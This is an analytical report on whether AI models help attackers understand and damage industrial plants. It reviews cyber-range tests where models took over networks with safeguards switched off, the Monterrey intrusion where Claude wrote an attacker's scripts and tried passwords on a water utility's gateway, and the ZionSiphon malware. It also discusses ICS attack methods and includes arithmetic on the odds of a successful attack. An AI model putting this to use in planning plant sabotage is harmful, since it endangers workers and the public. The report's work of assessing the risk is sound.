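All of this is knowledge of devices and software, the same kind that the attackers behind Triton had about safety controllers. It can help an intruder a great deal, but it does not include physical details of a plant, such as the strength of a particular pipe.

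According to Townsend, the models also adapted when something blocked them. This is useful for getting through a network, where a failed attempt often has no consequences, but in a running plant one may raise a pressure, trip a shutdown or bring someone to the control room. The advantage an agent gets from retrying in a laboratory might therefore disappear in a plant with alert operators.

Eight scenarios is also a small sample. If each scenario counts as one trial, a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 63 percent on similar scenarios. And the firm chose the scenarios itself, so they may not resemble the average refinery or waterworks.

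Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result, because most of its businesses in this area benefit when customers fear AI attackers. It sells industrial security services and advertises more than 500 assessments of industrial sites. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* says the firm released its August report on AI attackers alongside news of an addition to its line of AI security products and a claim that its defensive methods cut autonomous attackers' success by more than 95 percent. *Booz Allen Hamilton, OpenAI Team Up to Accelerate Secure AI* (Lyons-Burt, 2026) reports that the firm also has a partnership with OpenAI to supply AI for national security work.

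None of this makes the results false. In the August study, Booz Allen followed good practice by scoring models on the network's logs and ignoring the models' own accounts of what they had done. An equally strict test of plant damage would need to record what the agent predicted, how the measured temperature or level in the process then changed, and whether a safeguard stopped the change.

### Access is getting cheaper

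AI has made the clearest progress in getting through networks, a skill these industrial tests measure together with others. On 1 December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten AISI's hardest range, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its other run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

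*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research parts. The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords. They had to gain administrator control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI gave them no hints about how. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments and built their own tools.

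GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about 61 percent less than GPT-6 Astra's median run, which took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much shorter time in its headline, presumably for an unusually fast run.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human or AI security staff to respond to alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had intended the models to break into the outer machines before reaching protected services, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them skip that step. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services.

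These caveats affect how far the $168 figure applies outside the test, but they cannot explain the difference between the generations if GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network. Another evaluator, Irregular, found a similar improvement in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The average success rate on multi-stage attacks rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of challenges using real software and hardware, success on those labelled hard rose from 17 to 39 percent, though neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

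Other companies' models have this ability too. In Booz Allen's August tests, 17 of the 18 American and Chinese models got into the office network without help, though most of them stalled before taking it over. In a later edition, a Booz Allen addendum covers newer models and replaces some of the original rankings, which suggests that such results go out of date quickly.

Zero Energy contains no industrial process, so it tests none of the five parts of process comprehension. It is still relevant to whether process comprehension is the bottleneck, because easier access changes the value of the other steps.

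In the earlier chain of invented probabilities, adding 0.1 to comprehension raised the chance of damage by 1.2 percentage points. If access were certain and the other values stayed the same, that improvement would raise the chance of damage by twice as much, from 1.2 to 3.6 percent.

AISI's costs also show how cheaper access could raise the number of damaging attacks even if nobody learned anything new about plants. An attacker with $10,000 to spend on computing could afford 23 entries at $429 each, or 59 at $168. If each entry has a 0.012 probability of leading to damage, the chance of at least one damaging attack rises from about 24 percent to 51 percent. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, since they leave out every cost after entry and assume that the attempts are independent.

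Access may also indirectly improve an attacker's comprehension of the process. An intruder with administrator control of an office network can probably read the engineering documents stored there, so if AI makes that control easier to gain, it also makes the documents easier to get. How much AI could help the attacker understand them is a separate question.

Easier access to an office network matters less at sites where the controllers are already exposed. US agencies have been tracking a group that they believe is linked to Iran and that has attacked PLCs in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) notes that the group uses legitimate configuration software, so it doesn't need a software flaw. Such attackers did not need a model that could beat Zero Energy to reach the controllers.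 If damage at these sites stays rare, the reason must be something other than a lack of access, such as missing plant knowledge, working safeguards or a lack of interest in causing damage.

Testing an attack on the physical equipment has not become easier in the same way. A model can rehearse a network intrusion many times on virtual machines, as on AISI's range, but a simulated pump is only as accurate as its designer's assumptions about how pumps fail. Relief valves and overflow pipes also remain in place, however easily an attacker gains access.

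### The tests compared

The last column of the table covers only what the published results show. A test may have exercised more than its score reveals.

| Test | What the model was given | What counted as success | Result | Parts of process comprehension exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower, run by AISI | A foothold in a small, undefended network | Completing the whole range | An earlier Mythos Preview failed; a newer checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts | Unclear, because the industrial part has no separate score |
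| Water-plant exercise, run by PNNL and described by Anthropic | Purpose-built tools and attacks to emulate | Reconstructing an attack | Three hours instead of multiple weeks, by PNNL's estimate | None visible |
| Planning tests, run by Frenos and described by Sabin | Information about potential targets | A complete written plan | Roughly 90 percent for three models, 17.9 to 31.9 percent for three others | Possibly several, depending on the objectives and the grading |
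| Laboratory tests, run by Booz Allen and described by Townsend | An isolated industrial laboratory, with one route starting at the edge of the network | Meeting each scenario's objective | Every objective in eight scenarios, including movement of equipment | Probably some of what the signals stand for |
| Zero Energy, run by AISI | A network connection without passwords | Administrator control of the research systems | 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, and all 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra | None, because there was no industrial process |

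## Can AI supply the plant knowledge that attackers lack?

Industrial security specialists disagree about whether AI can supply the plant knowledge that most attackers lack, and they don't always mean the same thing by plant knowledge. One expert means recognising an industrial product on a company's network, while another means knowing how much pressure a particular pipe can take.

### Three positions

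Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consulting firm Accenture, believes that AI has largely removed the barrier. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes him as saying that models can guide "even someone that doesn't know anything about OT" into doing very dangerous things. Harry Thomas of Frenos, the company behind the planning tests, argues that attackers can now get from a model what they once had to learn from an engineer who knew the system. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security points out that only a dozen copies of a system may exist in the world, so an attacker who studied it could never reuse the work. He argues that this offers no protection if the study takes "$3 and three minutes".

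Alspach illustrates this view with an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where the attacker never got past a login page. Linares could correctly reply that the attacker used models from the winter of 2025–26 and that newer ones are much better at breaking in, but that would not show what the attacker would have done after logging in.

Jimmy Wylie, a malware analyst at Dragos who worked on Triton, thinks the need for site-specific knowledge is still a barrier to physically damaging cyberattacks. His main example is ZionSiphon, malware meant to raise chlorine levels at Israeli desalination plants, which the security company Darktrace described in April 2026. In Dragos' *ZionSiphon*, Wylie calls it a poor attempt to generate industrial malware with a language model. The malware searches for desalination software under made-up names, which probably came from the model. Wylie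 estimates that a working version would take months of research into desalination and the specific victim, and probably an intrusion to collect the information.

Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* explains why the author could not have looked up the missing details. Each vendor and site has its own way of matching the numbers in a controller to physical quantities, and no standard defines where the chlorine setting is. An attacker has to learn these details from the plant's own documents or by reconnaissance.

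A poorly made piece of malware, built by unknown people with an unknown model, is weak evidence of what a skilled hacker could do with a leading model. Wylie's attempt to recreate FrostyGoop, an existing piece of industrial malware, with AI coding assistants including Claude is a fairer test because Wylie is an expert. According to IIoT World's summary of Wylie's talk about the attempt at the S4x26 conference, AI sped up the work, but building malware that disrupts a physical process still required test equipment and an understanding of the target. However, the summary contains no measurements, and Wylie made the attempt before the release of the models that beat AISI's hardest range.

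Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial research team of the Russian security company Kaspersky, takes a position in between. Its *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) calls AI's first documented attempt to reach industrial equipment tentative and unsuccessful. But the team expects AI to soon close the gap between today's clumsy attackers and past specialists, such as those behind fast16, malware from 2005 that quietly altered the results of engineering simulations.

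Kaspersky reasons that industrial companies increasingly ask public models for help with plant problems, so the models accumulate knowledge that attackers will one day use. This assumes that the models learn from those questions. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes*, a blog post by an industrial security company, states that Anthropic does not train on customer data. That policy does not bind other developers, and Kaspersky's forecast does not depend on models learning from customers' questions, since they can also learn from engineering publications.

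Doc McConnell of Finite State, formerly of CISA, also takes a middle view, for a different reason. McConnell told Alspach that AI mainly lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers, and that much of what is done to industrial systems requires nothing new. This would matter most at exposed sites with weak safeguards, where many poorly informed attempts can be more dangerous than one well-informed attack.

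The experts also differ on which attackers benefit. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that machine-learning models of an industrial process would help advanced attackers fail less often but would not help less sophisticated ones. Dragos says almost the opposite about Monterrey: "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The two claims concern different kinds of help. CSET is discussing models trained on process data, and only a capable intruder can collect enough of it. Dragos is describing help from a chatbot, which any intruder can ask what a product is for.

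Nearly everyone in this dispute sells industrial security, and most of them gain when customers are worried. This makes Dragos's and Nozomi's dismissals of ZionSiphon a little more credible, because both companies passed up an easy chance to alarm people.

### What models know about engineering in general

In the second quarter of 2026, researchers disclosed an attack on an Israeli food producer that destroyed refrigeration compressors. The intruder put valves under manual control, and liquid refrigerant flowed into the compressors, which are built for gas. According to Help Net Security, engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, which handled the response, blames a group that it says the Iranian state directs.

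This is physical damage by any definition, and an important case for the thesis that process comprehension is the bottleneck. Kaspersky ICS CERT and Help Net Security both conclude that the attackers understood refrigeration well. They seem to infer this mostly from the result, which is risky because an intruder who opened valves without a plan might also have wrecked a compressor. If they are right, the case fits the thesis, since the attackers who broke the equipment understood it.

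The attackers had to know that liquid ruins a compressor. Refrigeration textbooks explain this, so a leading AI model could almost certainly supply it. The attackers also had to know which valves mattered at this site, but the screens of a refrigeration controller may well label them. Nobody has published evidence that the attackers used AI, but the case suggests that general engineering knowledge can supply much of what an attacker needs when the target is a common type of machine and its controls are easy to read.

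Models have a good deal of this general knowledge. In Kim's tests, they correctly diagnosed faults in a simulated chemical plant far more often than chance, though they may have memorized some of the answers. Insane Cyber describes a model that started decoding a vendor's proprietary communication protocol, got stuck, identified the manual it needed, and finished once it had the specification. This work normally takes a person weeks or months.

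But a novice may not know which questions to ask. ZionSiphon's developers apparently assumed that setting a chlorine pump to its maximum would poison the water. Nozomi Networks points out that engineers size these pumps for normal operation, so a pump cannot suddenly deliver 500 times its intended dose. A water engineer would have seen the problem at once, and a good model would probably have explained it if asked, but the developers seem to have asked for code and accepted what they got.

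### Drawings, logic and other site documents

The knowledge that Wylie and Nozomi consider decisive is mostly in a plant's own files. An intruder who steals the files still has to make sense of them, and AI looks most useful for that task.

Insane Cyber gave a leading model data from a real industrial site and got a solid first analysis in about ten minutes. Its chief executive, Dan Gunter, estimated that the company's best analyst would have needed about 120 hours. By that estimate, the model was about 720 times as fast, or roughly 100 times as fast if an expert then spends an hour checking its work. Gunter gave the estimate, which covers one investigation, in a public conversation with Rob Bair, Anthropic's head of national security, and both companies benefit from an impressive number.

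The analyst's security investigation differed from working out how to break a machine, but the two tasks share some steps. The company reports that models have picked out tag names from a historian's network traffic and recovered parts of a controller's logic while engineers were transferring it. It also considers models good at matching a number in a controller to what that number does in the physical process, the slow work that Green and colleagues described. The company does not report how often its models make these matches correctly.

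Drawings are probably harder for models than text. A P&ID is a dense picture in which a small symbol or a crossing line can change the meaning, and rare mistakes add up on a large drawing. A model that reads each connection correctly 99 percent of the time would get an entire 200-connection drawing right only about 13 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent accuracy, that rises to 82 percent.

An attacker needs to understand only the parts of the drawing that the plan depends on, but an error there, such as missing a check valve on the route the water has to take, may ruin the plan. The newer engineering software that Krotofil described also keeps much of the same information in records that a model can read as text. A company with well-organised files may therefore be easier for an AI-assisted thief to understand than one that relies on old drawings.

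Researchers had partly automated this kind of understanding before language models could do it well. In *PCaaD*, Green and colleagues relied on the standard functions that engineers usually copy from the vendor's library into a PLC's program, such as a counter, a safety-door monitor or the routine that holds a temperature steady. Each function arranges its data in the same way wherever engineers use it, so ordinary software could recognise some of the functions in a PLC from outside, without prior knowledge of the site, and work out what their data meant.

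This shows that some knowledge that seems site-specific is general, because thousands of plants contain the same vendor code. An attacker who learns how a library function works can use that knowledge at every plant that has it, much as the Aurora engineers had to work out only once how generators behave.

The researchers wrote that their approach "does not provide full process comprehension". An attacker who recognises a function that holds a temperature steady learns that the plant controls a temperature, but not what is in the vessel, how hot it can safely get or which relief valve would open. The technique supplies some of what the signals stand for, which is one of the five parts of process comprehension, and very little of the other four.

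The tests were also narrow, as most used one older family of Siemens controllers. The techniques worked on some related models, and initial experiments with other vendors' controllers suggested similar attacks were possible. Siemens replied that the weakness came from a 1990s design decision, which it could not easily change without breaking existing installations. It said its newer controllers had better protection and advised customers to restrict network access. The researchers suspected that attackers could bypass some of the newer protection but left that for later work.

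Language models could extend this approach to code that engineers wrote themselves, because a model can use names, comments and context, whereas the 2021 program needed a known pattern. Insane Cyber's experience suggests this already works to some extent.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Bair told Gunter that a model has no eyes, ears or hands inside a plant and doesn't know the plant manager. This is a good argument against trusting a chatbot's advice about a refinery, but it is less convincing about an AI agent that has broken into the refinery's control system, because that agent can read the plant's sensors and operate its valves and pumps.

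Whether data can replace experience depends on what the plant has recorded. If leaves have half blocked a water tank's overflow pipe, for example, a model that has only a drawing of the tank will still predict that the water will stop rising at the pipe.

Suppose the pump failed to switch off one night last autumn, and the historian recorded the level rising past the pipe at 0.00125 metres per second. The tank's base is 2 square metres, so the tank was gaining 0.0025 of the 0.006 cubic metres coming in each second. The pipe must have been carrying the other 0.0035, which is half the flow specified in the drawing. A model given that record could infer that the pipe was blocked, even with no information about the leaves. But if the water has never reached the pipe since the leaves fell, data from the tank will not show the blockage.

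Live data can therefore reveal unwritten facts about conditions the plant has been in, but attackers who want to break equipment often need to know about conditions it has never reached. Records of normal operation can still help to some extent. The program that Chen and colleagues trained learned enough from such records to push two small water plants out of their safe ranges. To learn more, an agent would have to experiment on the running process, with the same risk of discovery that Krotofil described for human attackers.

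Faulty instruments can also mislead a model. An agent that relied on the miscalibrated gauge at Texas City would have made the same mistake as the operator, unless it noticed that liquid was going in and not coming out. Models might be better than tired people at spotting such contradictions. Insane Cyber reports that a model at one mine found systems the operators did not know they had.

Some facts about a plant leave no trace in its control system, such as a bearing that sounds wrong or a supervisor who always walks past the pump at six. Staff sometimes mention these in emails, shift logs and maintenance requests, which an intruder can steal from the office network. A model that can read ten years of maintenance requests in an afternoon might extract more about the plant's routines than a new employee learns in a month. This is speculation, but it shows why Bair's description fits a model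 with only its training better than one that also has stolen records and live readings.

### What real intrusions show

Attackers who want this knowledge have mostly gathered it slowly. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, reports that several groups have moved on to stealing configuration files and alarm data and learning how physical processes work. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. One of the groups, which Dragos calls KAMACITE, spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure. Lee does not say that these groups used AI.

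#### Monterrey

The best-documented case of AI helping an intruder move towards industrial equipment comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker compromised nine government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered material from the operation and asked Dragos to examine the part concerning Monterrey's water and drainage utility. In a May 2026 account, Dragos describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

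Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models processed stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish. Claude also wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line program for exploring and exploiting the office network. Dragos found that the program's 49 modules relied on publicly known techniques. Defenders already knew these techniques, though the attacker may not have.

The attacker was looking for data and had no plan to attack industrial equipment. While surveying the network, Claude found a server that linked the office computers with the utility's industrial systems. Claude recognised what the server was for, rated it as a valuable target and noticed that a single password protected it. It then read the vendor's documentation, prepared a list of likely passwords and tried them. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the industrial network.

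In this case AI identified the target and supplied the code. Identifying the target may have been the more important contribution. A person could have done it by searching online for the product's name, but someone hunting for personal records in a network full of servers has no reason to look up each one. Claude found this one within hours. As Dragos points out, many more attackers know office networks than know industrial ones. If AI points even a few of those office-network attackers towards plants, the number of attempts will rise.

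Claude identified the kind of product the server ran, but nothing in the published account shows that it had any knowledge of how Monterrey's pumps, tanks or treatment works behaved. Help Net Security nevertheless concludes that a model which can recognise an industrial gateway supplies exactly what has held attackers back. That conclusion doesn't fit its own account of the Israeli food plant, where the scarce skill was refrigeration engineering. Recognising a gateway helps an attacker find a way in, but it falls far short of understanding how a waterworks operates.

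Dragos says that AI provided the attacker's industrial knowledge, and also that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities". These statements are consistent if the knowledge was ordinary product information that this particular attacker lacked.

#### The Siemens advisory

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for the Siemens S7 series, a widely used family of PLCs. According to NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, configuration and logic. The targets include safety controllers, and the affected industries include water, energy, chemicals and food.

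The attackers used AI to write code, but they found their targets with internet scanning services, which anyone could use long before language models. The scripts build on free software libraries that already handle communication with these controllers, so the models did not have to write the hardest part of the code. The agencies say that AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools. That is plausible, but they offer no comparison with attackers who work without AI.

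The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA assess that the attackers, once connected, are reading data to understand the sites and prepare for later changes. This supports the bottleneck thesis, because people who already understood these plants would have less need to study them. The agencies have also seen the attackers write to the controllers' memory, possibly as a test or to prepare for a later attack.

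The agencies do not say that AI is interpreting the data. They say that equipment damage and safety incidents could happen, but they report no cases of either. So the advisory is good evidence that AI is making it easier to write tools for controllers, and it suggests that attackers still want to understand the plants those controllers run.

The table separates what AI supplied in each case from what the attackers achieved. The entries are based on published evidence, so they may omit uses of AI that nobody has found.

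| Case | Did AI choose the target? | Did AI write the code? | Did AI supply understanding of the plant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility | Yes, it picked out the industrial gateway | Yes, mostly for the office network | None visible | Failed password attempts |
| Siemens controllers in the US | No, the attackers used scanning services | Yes | No evidence, though the attackers are collecting data | Reconnaissance and testing |
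| ZionSiphon | Unknown | Probably, and the code does not work | No, it invented the plant's details | None |
| Israeli food producer | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence, though the attackers seem to have understood refrigeration | Destroyed compressors |

There is no sign of AI use in the only one of these four cases that involved physical damage. But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and investigators usually can't tell whether an attacker asked a chatbot about plant equipment such as compressors. The Monterrey case became public in such detail only because Gambit recovered the attacker's files.

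### When a wrong answer is costly

A model that lacks information about a plant may still give a confident answer. Insane Cyber describes a model that was given unexplained data from a mine's powerhouse. The data showed equipment typical of the electricity grid, so the model misidentified the site as a power substation and planned a whole exercise on that basis. The mistake was hard to spot because every later conclusion followed sensibly from it.

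Defenders have a way to catch such errors. Insane Cyber makes its models finish one stage of the analysis before starting the next, and records whether each conclusion was observed, inferred or assumed. A licensed engineer has to review any claim that something will explode. An attacker could easily copy the first two precautions, but can't ask the plant's engineer to review the model's claims.

Mistakes can also destroy the equipment an attacker depends on. Researchers at the security company Forescout had Claude adapt a known attack on one PLC to a similar model. The adapted attack worked, but the final stage took eight and a half hours and about $536 in computing costs, compared with Wieczorek's three dollars, and an expert had to keep steering the AI away from false leads. When the researchers asked for a more ambitious attack, Claude's code overwrote part of the controller's permanent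 memory and ruined the controller.

In a laboratory, that means buying a new controller. In a working plant, part of the process might stop, staff would investigate, and the attacker would have lost the device the plan relied on. Forescout concedes that without AI, the same researcher might have done the first part faster, more cheaply and without disabling the controller. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, so repeating it now would probably take less expert help.

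How much such errors protect a plant depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a probability *s* of causing the intended damage and a probability *e* of exposing the attacker, and otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being exposed is then

*s* ÷ (*s* + *e*)

If each attempt had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of success and a 60 percent chance of exposure, the attacker would eventually succeed about 8 percent of the time. If a better model doubled the chance of success on each attempt to 10 percent, the chance of eventual success would rise to about 14 percent. If the chance of exposure instead fell to 5 percent because nobody watches the site at night, the attacker would eventually succeed half the time without understanding the plant any better.

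Experts reach different conclusions about AI's mistakes because they look at different plants. At a refinery with a working safety instrumented system and an alert control room, a wrong guess shuts down the plant or prompts an operator to investigate, and the attacker may not get another chance. At an unattended pumping station, an AI agent can guess, check the result and try again.

Attackers can also practice on a simulator or a spare controller, where nobody notices a failure. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt is more likely than not to succeed at least once in 14 independent attempts. With AI, each attempt takes less effort, but the results apply to the real plant only as far as the copy matches it. If a simulator is built from drawings that omit something present at the plant, such as leaves, a plan can succeed or fail in the simulator for the wrong reason.

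Repetition helps less if the attempts share the same false belief. If there is a 30 percent chance that a model has misidentified the plant and never reconsiders, at least 30 percent of such attacks will fail however often it tries. Feedback can fix this, because an agent that sees a valve do something unexpected may revise its view of the whole plant. Insane Cyber's model did so in one case, but it needed a small hint from someone who knew what the traffic was. The model had described that traffic only in general terms, and after the hint it went back and found the historian's tags.

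Attackers can also tolerate more errors than defenders. A company that lets AI advise its operators may find a 1 percent error rate unacceptable, since one bad recommendation could injure someone. An attacker who doesn't care which of a hundred poorly protected sites breaks can accept 99 failures. Some errors may even cause the damage the attacker wants, because an agent that misunderstands a pump can still burn it out if no alarm or safeguard stops it.
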